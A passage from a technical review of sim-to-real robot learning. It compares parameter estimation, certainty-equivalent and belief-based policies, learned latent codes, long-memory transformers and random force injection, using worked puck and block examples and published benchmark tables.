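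|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, four legs | 50 | 7.3% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| G1, humanoid | 68 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Crazyflie, small drone | 17 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

On the drone, E-optimal design did better still, at 1.6%. The researchers also retrained the Go2's walking policy with each set of estimates. In the simulated target, the robot fell in 0.7% of trials with estimates from the new method, 2.6% with estimates from ordinary commands, and 22% with the simulator's default parameters, so most of the benefit came from fitting the parameters by either method.

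The advantage was smaller on a real humanoid, the Booster K1. The researchers fitted 60 motor and joint parameters and tested predictions on new recordings. Compared with the default model, prediction error fell by 14.4% with the designed motion, 11.9% with ordinary commands and 10.0% with the A-optimal method. They report that improvements in control remained limited.

A competing approach tries to recover only some of the parameters. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher information to pick the parameters that the data can determine, then look for motions that are informative about those after allowing for the rest. On the G1 they selected 16 of 119 parameters, which accounted for 53% of the error in predicting the robot's motion. Across four robots, their method predicted motion 35% better than one that looked for motions informative about every parameter,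 although both estimated the parameters about equally badly.

In the trajectory-design study's test on the Go2, this method had an average error of 37% over all 50 parameters, the worst in the comparison. This is consistent with the method's aim of recovering only some of them. The selective approach seems in principle the better fit for a conditioned policy, which needs only the quantities that affect the correct action. Those quantities depend on the task. In the block example, the policy needs only one combination of mass and friction when the target acceleration is constant, but needs both values when it varies.

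### Acting on a single estimate

Even a good experiment leaves some uncertainty about the parameters, which the policies described so far ignore. They receive one estimate ξ̂ and choose the action that would be best if ξ̂ were exactly right, an approach called certainty equivalence.

Certainty equivalence is optimal when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and only the state is uncertain. An unknown parameter usually multiplies the state or the action, so the problem no longer meets these conditions. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much certainty equivalence can lose in general. The limit shrinks with the expected estimation error, and if that error falls fast enough, the total loss stays bounded however long the system runs. This supports using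 conditioned policies with good estimators, provided that a small change in ξ causes only a small change in the dynamics and the cost.

The task of sliding a puck towards the edge of a table violates that requirement. A puck launched at speed v slides a distance v²/(2μg). The edge is 1 m away, and μ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The score is the distance travelled, or zero if the puck falls off, and every plan aims to stop the puck at least 10 cm short of the edge.

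Suppose a controller must slide a puck 0.9 m along a table whose friction coefficient μ is either 0.2 or 0.4. If it plans for the average, 0.3, it launches the puck with v² = 5.4 m²/s² (taking g = 10 m/s²). On the slippery surface the puck then travels 1.35 m and falls off the table. A cautious launch with v² = 3.6 m²/s² keeps the puck on the table in both cases, but on the rougher surface it stops after 0.45 m. A third plan starts with a gentle push at v² = 0.4 m²/s². The puck moves 10 cm if μ is 0.2 and 5 cm if μ is 0.4, so the controller can work out μ from the distance and choose the correct speed for the real launch.

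| Plan | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for the average μ | 1.35 m, falls off | 0.68 m | 0.34 |
| Cautious launch | 0.90 m | 0.45 m | 0.68 |
| Test slide, then launch | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 0.90, less the cost of the test |

The test is worth making if it loses less than 0.22 points. A certainty-equivalent policy will never make it, however small the loss, because it treats its estimate as exact and so assigns no value to new information. Bozkurt and colleagues make the same point about any action whose only benefit is information.

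A robust policy trained on both surfaces would learn the cautious launch, and so would beat a conditioned policy given μ = 0.3. The conditioned policy's input was always correct in training, so it had no reason to learn caution. Perturbing the robot's body without updating its description, as Bohlinger and Peters do, should teach some caution. Preiss and colleagues subtracted the estimator's error from the reward to teach the policy to favour motions that made estimation easier, but saw no significant effect.

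### Acting on a range of possibilities

The alternative is to give the policy a belief, which is a probability distribution over ξ. For the puck, a single estimate of μ is not enough to choose the best v². An estimate of 0.3 calls for v² = 5.4 if μ is certainly 0.3, but v² = 3.6 is better if μ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. A policy that also receives the spread of the estimate, which is zero in the first case and 0.1 in the second, can choose a different v² in each.

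The best launch also depends on the belief about the surface. Let p be the probability that the surface is the slippery one. A bold launch with v² = 7.2 travels 0.9 m on the other surface but falls off the slippery one, so it scores 0.9(1 − p) on average. The cautious launch scores 0.9p + 0.45(1 − p) on average, so the bold launch is better only when p is below one third.

The formal version of this is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which *EUBRL* (2025) credits to work by Duff in 2002. Its state combines the physical state with the current belief about the parameters, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calls this combination a hyper-state. Each action changes the physical state and, through Bayes' rule, the belief. A policy that maximises expected reward in this larger process is Bayes-optimal. It makes the test slide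 exactly when the expected reward gained from the information exceeds the expected reward lost by sliding.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a slippery racing track, where a Bayes-optimal driver usually scores lower at first than one who already knows the track, because it has to explore. Control engineers reached a similar idea much earlier. Mendez and colleagues credit Feldbaum's theory of dual control with showing that the best decision may give up some immediate performance for information that improves later decisions.

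Exact solutions are rarely possible because the space of beliefs is enormous and the belief changes after every step. A common shortcut, described in *EUBRL*, is to plan as if the current belief will never change and to update it only between plans. For the puck, this shortcut finds the cautious launch but never the test slide, because gathering information has no value under the assumption that the belief won't change.

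Learning can also approximate the solution. A history-based policy trained over whole episodes can in principle learn to make test slides, because its memory lets later actions use the information from them. Training a conditioned policy with the true ξ cannot teach it to do this, because that training doesn't reward gathering information about ξ.

Iannotta and colleagues use single estimates, and they describe policies that receive a belief as a separate line of research. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), for example, the policy receives a learned code for the belief, which is updated after each attempt at a task. On a real Franka arm, the researchers could read an object's centre of mass from this code with a linear formula, although the robot had not been given that information.

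*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) uses the belief to retrain the policy instead. A network infers a distribution over simulator parameters from the robot's recent motion, and the policy then practises on values drawn from it, in place of ranges set by hand. A second learned component decides how much of the spread to keep for each parameter:

ξ̃ = ξ̄ + c ⊙ (ξ − ξ̄),

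where ξ is a draw from the distribution, ξ̄ is its centre, and each entry of c lies between 0 and 1. With every entry at 1, the policy trains against the full uncertainty. As the entries approach 0, it trains on the single best estimate, which is certainty equivalence again. The setting can differ between parameters, so training can keep the uncertainty about wheel friction, for instance, while ignoring most of the uncertainty about the terrain.

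## Can a learned code replace named parameters?

A conditioned policy rarely needs every parameter separately. The policy for the point mass with an unknown motor needed only the ratio of motor gain to mass. Many researchers therefore replace ξ with a latent code z, like the three-number code that Yu and colleagues searched over on their small humanoid. Methods differ in how they learn the code and how a real robot obtains it. Each choice removes or loosens some of the five assumptions behind named parameters.

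### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Later researchers often compare their codes with Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg. Training takes place entirely in simulation:

1. The simulator supplies 17 quantities: the mass on the robot and its position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction of the ground, and the local height of the terrain. An encoder network f compresses them into a code of eight numbers, z = f(ξ).
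2. The policy receives z, the state and its own previous action, and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and the encoder together on reward alone, so the encoder keeps whatever information helps the robot walk. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer with one GPU.
3. The 17 quantities are privileged information, meaning that the simulator has them but the real robot can't measure them. A second network φ, the "adaptation module", therefore learns to predict the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

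ẑ_t = φ(s_{t−50}, a_{t−50}, …, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Training the module to minimise ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖² takes another three hours. The policy runs on the module's own predictions while the encoder supplies the correct code as the label, as in the repair of Yu and colleagues' 2017 estimator. Here, though, the module starts with random weights, so the early data contain a lot of bad walking.

The robot's small onboard computer runs the policy 100 times a second and the module ten times. The code can be a tenth of a second out of date, but loads and floors seldom change that fast. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the whole half-second history as input. It produced unnatural gaits, did worse in simulation, and could run only ten times a second on the robot.

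The method loosens the assumption that ξ stays constant. During training, the simulator redraws the parameters with probability 0.004 at each step, about once every 2.5 seconds on average, so the policy and the module are both trained on mid-walk changes.

### Parameters with the same effect

Kumar and colleagues argue that a learned code avoids part of the identifiability problem. Some parameters "covary with identical effects on observables", and the code can merge them because it has fewer dimensions than ξ. The code also doesn't have to be physically correct, as long as it leads to the right action.

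The full-strength motor with a 2 kg load and the motor at 80% strength with a 1.6 kg load moved identically, so an estimator of named parameters has two correct answers for the same motion and outputs values in between. If the encoder gives both systems the same code, the module has a single correct answer.

Nothing in training forces the encoder to do this, though. Suppose one entry of the code is 3 for the first system and 5 for the second, and the policy responds identically to both values. Merging the two codes wouldn't increase the reward, so training may leave them separate. The module receives the same motion from both systems and predicts the average, 4, which the policy may associate with a very different system. Compressing 17 numbers into eight makes merging more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

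Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, make a similar objection: the encoder can place systems that behave alike at arbitrary distances from each other. They compute the code from motion to begin with. One network turns a window of recent motion into z, and another uses z to predict the next state. A contrastive loss then organises the codes. For two segments i and j from the same simulated environment, it is

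ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/λ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/λ) ],

where sim measures the similarity of two codes, k runs over the other segments in the batch, and λ sets how strongly the closest codes dominate the sum. The loss is small when z_i is much closer to z_j than to the codes of other environments.

The network's only input is motion, so it must give the same code to two systems that move identically. Xu and colleagues use the simulator's parameters in training only to decide which segments belong together. They also prove an upper bound on the drop in performance in a new environment. The bound rises with how sharply the code can change between similar motions, and the contrastive loss limits that sharpness. Lowering this upper bound is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller drop, because the actual drop can fall anywhere below the bound.

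Merging also helps only when the policy can ignore the difference between the merged systems. In the block task, the policy can ignore it only while the target acceleration stays constant. If the target varies, the code has to encode both mass and friction, and a single push leaves them as ambiguous as before. A code therefore relaxes the fourth assumption but doesn't remove it, because the motion must still contain the information the policy needs.

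### Foam, sand and oil

A code learned from simulator parameters can represent only distinctions that exist in the simulator. The A1's policy trained in a simulator with rigid bodies on uneven but rigid ground. Feet never sank there, so nothing in training led the encoder to represent soft ground in z.

The real robot still coped with ground of this kind. Kumar and colleagues report that it walked on sand, mud and dirt without failure and succeeded in every trial on a memory-foam mattress and uneven foam. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

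In a recording of one oil crossing, two of the eight numbers in the code shifted when the robot began to slip. The robot then applied more torque at the knee and roughly recovered its stepping rhythm, and the two numbers stayed at their new level while the floor was slippery. When someone threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back, its body dipped and recovered, and the plotted numbers in the code again jumped and stayed changed.

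Low friction and extra load were both in the training list, so the method should produce these two responses. Sand and foam were not, and for them the module probably outputs the code of whichever simulated condition would have produced the most similar motion. A foot that sinks and drags may look like a heavier load or a lower patch of ground, and pushing harder helps in all of these cases. Kumar and colleagues analysed the code only for oil and the added load, so this explanation is a guess.

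The same mechanism should fail when the right response to the nearest simulated condition is wrong for the actual one. Dao and Fern's spring tied to a robot's leg is a likely example, because no values of the friction and armature they adjusted could reproduce its effect.

The hardware tests don't show how much the code contributed. With the module switched off, the robot did much worse and mostly stood still under heavy loads, but its policy had been trained with the code as an input. Kumar and colleagues didn't test the robot with a policy trained without a code, because they wanted to avoid damaging the robot.

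### Codes learned without parameter values

Rapid Motor Adaptation infers its code from the motion of the task itself, which fails if that motion reveals too little, as with the arm that learns about a ball only by striking it. Zhou and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a separate probing policy, which acts for ten steps before the task begins. Its purpose is to reveal the environment, so they needed a reward that measures how much it reveals:

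1. Run a task policy in many simulated environments and record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For some of the data, put different environments in the same state and apply the same action, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the environment.
2. Train two networks to predict the next state. One receives only the state and the action. The other also receives an embedding, a short code that a further network computes from the ten probing steps.
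3. Reward the probing policy with the prediction error of the first network minus that of the second, measured on transitions kept out of training.
4. Alternate between training the predictors and training the probing policy. Then freeze the probing policy and the embedding network, and train the task policy π(a | s, z) with the embedding as z.

Suppose the environments are the earlier 2 kg and 4 kg blocks, with μ = 0.3, and the recorded action is a 12 N push. The blocks accelerate at 3 m/s² and 0 m/s². Without an embedding, the best prediction is 1.5 m/s² for both, with a squared error of 2.25. If the probe lets the block coast, both blocks slow at 3 m/s², so the embedding contains no information about which block it is, and the reward is zero. If the probe pushes the block, the embedding can encode the mass, which can reduce the error to zero and raise the reward to 2.25.

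Zhou and colleagues also tried rewarding the probe with the task policy's final score. Learning was slow because a high score might be due to the task policy rather than the probe.

The method doesn't need the values of any parameters, even in training, but the training data must identify which trajectories came from the same environment. An extra loss uses this information to keep the embeddings of different environments apart.

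Probing changes the robot's state, but in the main experiments the simulator reset the robot before the task began. When the task had to continue from where the probe ended, the method still did better than its competitors on the hopper, but only matched a robust policy on the ball-striking arm. The embedding also stays fixed for the whole episode, so the policy cannot detect a floor that changes halfway through.

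Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto (2022), in *Context is Everything*, went further and trained on real objects. Their encoder turns each recorded transition into a vector, and the simplest version averages the vectors to give z. A second network uses z to predict the result of an action, and both networks train on prediction error alone. The researchers only need to know which transitions involved the same object.

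They used this to teach a robot arm to slide objects to targets beyond its reach. Nobody had measured the objects' masses or friction, so a method that learns to estimate named parameters could not be trained on this data. After a few practice slides with an unfamiliar object, the arm slid it to within 5 cm of the target 57% of the time, compared with 43% when it used a model without a code. The arm chose its slides by searching over actions with the prediction network instead of using a conditioned policy, but a policy could take the same code as input.

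Both methods produce a single code, with no indication of how reliable it is. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, infer a probability distribution instead. Each transition D_i contributes a bell-shaped curve over possible codes, and the encoder multiplies the curves:

q(z | D) ∝ Π_i Ψ(z | D_i).

If N transitions each give a curve of width σ, the product has width σ/√N, so 25 transitions narrow it to σ/5. The policy acts cautiously while the estimate is poor and takes more risks as the estimate improves, which suits a self-driving car in its first minutes on a real road. But the formula treats every transition as independent evidence, so 25 repeats of one push could narrow the curve as much as 25 different pushes, even though the repeats can't separate mass from friction.

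### Searching for a code

Another approach is to learn a space of codes in simulation and then search it for the one that suits the real system. Ding (2021), in *Not Only Domain Randomization*, searches by prediction error:

1. In simulation, train an encoder that compresses ξ into z, together with a forward model F that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the conditioned policy with z as input.
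3. Record motion in the new environment and find the code that makes the forward model most accurate:

z* = argmin_z Σ_t ‖F(s_t, a_t, z) − s_{t+1}‖².

4. Run the policy with z*.

This resembles the offline fits of named parameters, but the learned model replaces the simulator, so nobody has to reset a simulator to match the recorded states. The search also covers fewer numbers. The code had four numbers for a simulated cheetah with 13 varying parameters, and two for a double pendulum with five.

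The search worked well on both the cheetah and the pendulum. The cheetah earned an average reward of 8,052 with the code found by search and 8,195 with the code computed from its true parameters. But the search used 100 episodes of recorded motion for each new cheetah and 1,000 for each new pendulum, and Ding tested it only in simulation. It also assumes that the new environment resembles the training data. When it doesn't, Ding proposes widening the training ranges.

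Ding's encoder is also trained to make the original parameters recoverable from the code. This rewards it for keeping parameters distinct even when no motion could tell them apart, which works against the merging that Kumar and colleagues wanted.

Hu and colleagues search by reward, on a real humanoid. Their 2025 method starts with a policy that receives its code through FiLM. Next they freeze the policy, take the average of the codes from all the simulated training environments, and use reinforcement learning to improve that one code for all of them at once:

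z̃ = argmax_z Σ_i J_i(π(a | s, z)),

where J_i is the expected reward in environment i. With its code fixed at z̃, the policy behaves like a robust policy, but the code remains adjustable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on the real robot changes the code again while the policy's weights stay frozen. The code has 1,024 numbers, although the simulator varied only six kinds of quantity, so its purpose is to make the policy adjustable, not to compress the parameters.

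The 56 cm tall robot walks on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it by elastic ropes. The arm yields to sideways and forward movement, gradually lowers the robot to reduce support, and lifts it after a fall. The treadmill adjusts its speed to keep the robot upright and in place, and that speed provides the reward. Twenty minutes of tuning the code this way roughly doubled the walking speed. In a test at a fixed speed, tuning reduced the vertical force on the ropes from 3.7 N to 1.0 N. When the researchers tuned the policy's weights directly instead, the reward rose at first and then collapsed.

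#### Do inferred codes overfit?

Hu and colleagues considered an adaptation module but rejected it because they regard codes inferred from history as "prone to overfitting" when real dynamics are far from the training data. A module trained only in simulation to infer codes from motion may output a poor code for motion that the simulation never produced. They offer two measurements to support their view.

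The first is the collapse described earlier, in which the FiLM policy's return fell to about 10 when a module had to infer the code. The concatenating policy didn't collapse, so the cause seems to be the combination of inference and FiLM. Hu and colleagues suspect that FiLM is more sensitive to small errors in the code. The test was in simulation, so it doesn't show what happens with unfamiliar real dynamics.

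The second measurement, made on the real robot, is more relevant. The paper's version of Rapid Motor Adaptation walked but often leaned forward until the arm had to keep it from falling.

| Policy on the real humanoid | Torso pitch (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Code inferred from history | 0.212 rad (12°) |
| One shared code, not tuned on the robot | 0.064 rad (4°) |
| One shared code, tuned on the robot | 0.053 rad (3°) |

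The untuned shared code did much better than the inferred one. This is the fairest comparison, because neither policy had been tuned on the robot. But the inferred code entered by concatenation and the shared one through FiLM. Hu and colleagues had also shortened the module's history from 50 steps to 15, because the humanoid's larger state made a long history hard to train on. The result is a good reason to try a fixed code first on an unstable robot, but it doesn't establish that overfitting caused the difference.

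### Long memory instead of a code

A policy can also work without either the parameter input or the code. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gives a walking policy only its own past states and actions, with no target to predict. Early history-based policies worked on the same principle, but *LocoFormer* uses a longer memory and more varied training.

The policy is a transformer that processes its history in segments of 128 steps. Each of its six layers can use stored results from the previous segment, so together they extend the policy's reach by six segments, to 7 × 128 = 896 steps. That is about 18 seconds, 36 times as long as the history in Rapid Motor Adaptation. Training used about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. Their masses, motor gains and joint limits varied widely.

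The training objective also changes. The policy makes several attempts with the same robot, and its memory carries over from one to the next. It maximises

E [ R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k ],

where R_i is the reward in attempt i (leaving out the discount on later rewards). A fall in the first attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to better walking later. This is the incentive behind the test slide of the puck.

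The policy seems to form something like a code on its own. Liu and colleagues tracked the activity of one layer while the policy controlled four types of simulated humanoid. It was similar for all four during the first second and had separated into distinct clusters by the fifth. Memory alone is not enough, since a recurrent network trained in the same way covered 37% of the distance to its goals on unseen simulated robots, while the transformer covered 96%.

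On real robots, the policy adapted to several changes that training had not included:

- With one knee locked, a walking Go2 tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds.
- With its lower legs cut off, a robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then found that large swings of the thigh moved it forward.
- A robot standing on two legs with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

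Liu and colleagues describe these as demonstrations and give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that such adaptation is possible but not how often it works. Training the policy also took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, and people still had to design the generator that produced the training robots.

*RoboTTT* (2026) extends long memories to robots that use cameras, describing a policy with a context of 8,000 time steps. The policy stores experience by updating some of its weights as it runs, so the time per decision doesn't grow with the history. After a single video of a person doing a task, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the competing methods failed every time.

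A long history can also teach a policy to copy its previous action. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model learning from recorded motion can often predict the next action well this way. In the block task, such a policy would push with 20 N because it had just pushed with 20 N, however the block responded. The report's remedy is to sample the history at random during training.

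### Which assumptions remain

The table sorts the methods by the five assumptions behind named parameters. "Loosens" means the method still depends on a weaker version of the assumption.

| Method | Complete list | Inside trained range | Constant values | Recoverable from motion | True values in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Keeps | Keeps | Loosens | Loosens | Keeps |
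| Ding | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Loosens | Keeps |
| Hu and colleagues | Loosens | Loosens | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| Zhou and colleagues | Loosens | Keeps | Keeps | Loosens | Drops |
| Xu and colleagues | Loosens | Keeps | Loosens | Loosens | Drops |
| Han and Feng | Loosens | Keeps | Keeps | Loosens | Drops |
| Evans and colleagues | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Loosens | Drops |
| Liu and colleagues | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens | Drops |

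Only Evans and colleagues drop the complete list entirely, because real objects differ in every way that objects can. The policies trained in simulation depend on someone programming the right kinds of variation, even if no network receives a parameter's name or value. Hu and colleagues reduce this dependence by tuning for reward on the real robot, where a code can compensate for an effect that the simulator lacks.

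Every method remains at least partly limited by the range it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues state that training should cover whatever the robot will encounter, although their robot carried 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, respond by also changing the policy's weights. They argue that a history encoder struggles to reconstruct the physics under severe disturbances, so the policy reacts to problems instead of anticipating them. The policy for their two-legged robot still uses a code inferred from history. They also train a network in simulation to predict the robot's motion, then refine it on recordings from the real robot under the new conditions. The recordings come from several versions of the policy, including earlier and noisier ones, because one good policy would produce too little variety. The policy then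 trains inside the refined network, with no further time on the robot.

Dai and colleagues tested this with a load of 80% of the robot's weight and on an oiled floor. The drawback is that someone has to record data for each new condition, and the robot has to stay upright well enough to produce it, whereas an inferred code is available within a second.

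## Does conditioning beat simpler policies in tests?

Estimators, codes and probing all take extra work to build, so they are worth using only if they outperform the robust policy, which receives only the current state.

Conditioning can disappoint for two reasons. The right action may hardly depend on ξ, and then even the true values won't help. Or it may depend on ξ a great deal, but the policy receives a poor estimate. A test can tell these cases apart if it includes a robust policy, an oracle policy with the true ξ, and a policy that works from an estimate or a code. Let J be each policy's average score in the test environments. The oracle's lead, J_oracle − J_robust, shows roughly how much the true ξ is worth. The part of that lead that survives estimation is

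share = (J_estimated − J_robust) / (J_oracle − J_robust).

A share of 1 means the policy matches the oracle, a share of 0 means it does no better than the robust policy, and a negative share means using the estimates made performance worse.

### Hopping, striking and walking in simulation

Zhou and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 on their simulated hopper, which had eight varying parameters, and on their ball-striking arm, which had two. They trained on five values of each parameter and tested on other values, mostly between those five. Kumar and colleagues ran one in 2021 on a simulated version of their four-legged robot, with test ranges slightly wider than the training ranges. They trained each kind of policy three times and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes.

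| Policy | Hopper, reward (higher is better) | Ball, distance from target (lower is better) | Four-legged robot, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters (oracle) | 1474 | 0.133 m | 76.2% |
| Learned code | 1303 | 0.162 m | 73.5% |
| History-based, last ten steps | 1143 | 0.259 m | not reported |
| Robust | 1025 | 0.297 m | 62.4% |
| Estimated parameters | 1033 | 1.113 m | 56.5% |

The true parameters helped on all three tasks. The oracle's lead on the hopper is larger than it looks, because the hopper earns one point per step for staying upright. A hopper that only stood for a full 1,000-step episode would score about 1,000, close to the robust policy's score.

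With estimated parameters instead of the true values, the policies kept only 2% of this lead on the hopper. On the other two tasks the lead became a deficit, equal to 43% of the lead on the four-legged robot and about five times the lead on the striking task. With learned codes, they kept 62% of the lead on the hopper, 82% on the four-legged robot and 80% on the striking task.

On the four-legged robot, the policy with estimated parameters fell sooner than the robust policy but travelled slightly farther (1.17 m against 1.13 m) and earned more reward for moving forward. This fits the usual description of robust policies as cautious.

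Each team ran the rival methods itself. Kumar and colleagues gave every learned policy the same architecture and settings, and Zhou and colleagues gave most of theirs the same small network. Even so, a team tends to pick settings that suit its own method, so the learned codes' lead may be somewhat inflated. The comparison between estimated parameters and the robust policy is easier to trust, because both were rival methods and neither team had a reason to favour one over the other.

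Part of the lead held by Zhou and colleagues' probing policy comes from resetting the simulator after probing. Without the reset, its reward on the hopper fell to 1193, which removed 37% of the lead. Memory did not help reliably. A recurrent policy scored 917 on the hopper, below the robust policy, but a policy given the last ten steps directly beat the robust policy on both tasks.

Kumar and colleagues made their test hard by redrawing the parameters about once a second. Each step had a 1% chance of a redraw, so about 40% of the adaptation module's 50-step histories contained a change. The module still kept most of the oracle's lead. A method that used trial runs in the test environment to search for the best code had the lowest success rate, 41.7%, because the parameters changed faster than it could adapt.

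### How much ξ matters depends on the task

In 2025, Iannotta and colleagues compared three published ways of training an estimator, without adding a method of their own. One estimator outputs the named parameters. Another outputs a code that helps a second network predict the next state. The third outputs a code learned only by improving the policy's training objective. In all three cases, the policy trains on the estimator's output from the start, so it can learn to allow for the estimator's errors. Yu and colleagues' 2017 policy trained only on true parameter values.

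The first task was to swing up and balance a pendulum whose gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times the standard value. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, and values closer to zero are better. The estimators in the table use a transformer.

| What varies | Robust | Named parameters | Code from prediction | Code from policy objective | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
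| Mass | −175 | −163 | −175 | −165 | −148 |
| Length | −348 | −212 | −240 | −221 | −160 |
| Gravity, length and mass | −575 | −420 | −415 | −382 | −384 |

Knowing the length helped about seven times as much as knowing the mass. This is plausibly because a pendulum's resistance to turning grows with the square of its length but only in proportion to its mass, so length has more effect on how hard the motor should push.

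Here the named parameters did well, with a share of 81% when all three quantities varied. There were only three numbers to estimate, and the pendulum's swing is directly related to all of them. The type of estimator network also mattered. With a simpler one, which encodes each transition separately and averages the results, the return was −374 when only the mass varied, far worse than with no estimate at all, and results differed widely between training runs.

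Longer histories made most estimators slightly worse. Iannotta and colleagues explain that the policy acts on incomplete information until the history fills up, so a longer history delays the first good estimate.

The benchmark by Benad and colleagues tests an extreme dependence on ξ. Many of its tasks reverse the effect of every motor command. On tasks with such incompatible contexts, policies given the true parameters scored 0.74, compared with 0.41 for domain randomisation.

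The block example shows why this helps conditioning so much. Suppose that half the time the motor runs backwards, so a command of 10 N pushes the block the wrong way. A policy that receives only position and speed has no good first command, because either direction is wrong half the time and the two correct commands average to zero. The motor's direction is a parameter that reverses the correct command, but a single push is enough to reveal it.

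Methods that infer the context should therefore do well on these tasks, and they did. A recurrent policy that received no parameters scored 0.73 on the incompatible contexts, and a policy with a basic inferred code scored 0.72. Benad and colleagues' method, which infers a code and uses it to generate some of the network's weights, scored 0.80. It beat the policies that received the true parameters, including one that used them to generate weights (0.77). An oracle policy's score is an upper bound only for networks that use ξ equally well. The recurrent policy had many more weights than the others, which may partly explain its score.

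Both studies keep ξ fixed during an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) points out that most research on contextual reinforcement learning does the same. It extends CARL, the benchmark that supplied the pendulum, with contexts that change on a schedule. Results from fixed contexts don't show how quickly an estimator would detect a change.

### Pushing a box with a hidden weight

Iannotta and colleagues then used a real Franka arm, which had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In one version of the task, the mass and the two friction coefficients varied, and in the other, the position of the centre of mass along the box varied too. They trained each kind of policy three times. They tested each policy five times on every combination of three surfaces and four boxes with different fillings, for a total of 60 trials.

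| Policy | Simulated, centre of mass fixed | Real, centre of mass fixed | Simulated, centre of mass varies | Real, centre of mass varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Named parameters | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Code from prediction | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Code from policy objective | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Oracle | 0.97 | – | 0.95 | – |

With the centre of mass fixed, giving the policy the true parameters added only four points in simulation. Moving the centre of mass raised the oracle's lead to 27 points, because the arm then has to push in a different place. If the tool pushes the box 2 cm to the right of its middle and the centre of mass is in the middle, the box turns left. If heavy filling has moved the centre of mass 4 cm to the right, the same push passes to the left of it and the box turns right.

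Policies given the named parameters had none of this 27-point lead. On the real arm they succeeded about as often as the robust policy and earned a lower return. Iannotta and colleagues acknowledge this exception, although their abstract says conditioned policies did better in all settings. The policy given the code from prediction kept 37% of the lead in simulation and was 16 points ahead of the robust policy on the real arm. The real-arm result is the best evidence in this group that an inferred code can help on hardware, though it comes from one task and three training runs per method.

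The code from the policy objective was less consistent. One of its three training runs failed even in simulation, which lowered the average, but its best run had the highest success rate of any policy on the real arm (0.63). Iannotta and colleagues did not test a policy with memory, so we can't tell whether a separate estimator was necessary.

### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, ran a broader test on a real Sawyer arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a puck to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target and stopped there. They tried Yu and colleagues' online identification and Zhou and colleagues' probing policy, both of which earlier work had tested only in simulation.

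They also tried a much simpler idea called random force injection. The simulator keeps one fixed set of parameters but adds a random force f_r to the equations of motion at every step:

M(q) v̇ = (the usual forces) + f_r,

where M(q) is the mass matrix and v̇ the acceleration. In the block task, the simulator would contain only the 2 kg block. A real 4 kg block under a 10 N push slows at 0.5 m/s², and the simulated 2 kg block does exactly the same when the random force is −5 N. The policy therefore trains on this motion and learns to correct it with its next push, even though it never trains on a heavier block. The imitation is imperfect, because a real difference in mass persists while the random forces average out to zero.

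Parameter randomisation involved 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, while random forces needed only 7 to 13 ranges. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days tuning the parameter ranges and a few hours tuning the forces.

The table shows success rates on the real arm, with simulation success rates in brackets. Each real-arm rate for reaching or pushing comes from 21 trials, and each one for sliding comes from seven, for a total of 469 trials.

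| Policy | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0.19 (1.0) | 0.19 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) |
| Random parameters | 0.62 (0.99) | 0.33 (0.55) | 0 (0.40) |
| Random parameters, with memory | 0.14 (0.99) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0 (0.68) |
| Random forces | 0.86 (1.0) | 0.81 (1.0) | 0.14 (0.78) |
| Random forces, with memory | 0.10 (1.0) | 0.38 (0.33) | 0 (0.80) |
| Probing policy and code | 0.05 (0.97) | 0.38 (0.34) | 0 (0) |
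| Online identification | 0 (0) | not run (0) | 0 (0.22) |

The simulated results don't compare the methods fairly, because the team tested each method in the kind of simulator it was trained in, and a simulator with fixed parameters is easier. On the real arm, the random-forces method did best on every task, although its 0.14 success rate for sliding is one success in seven trials, and the object fell off the plate in four of them.

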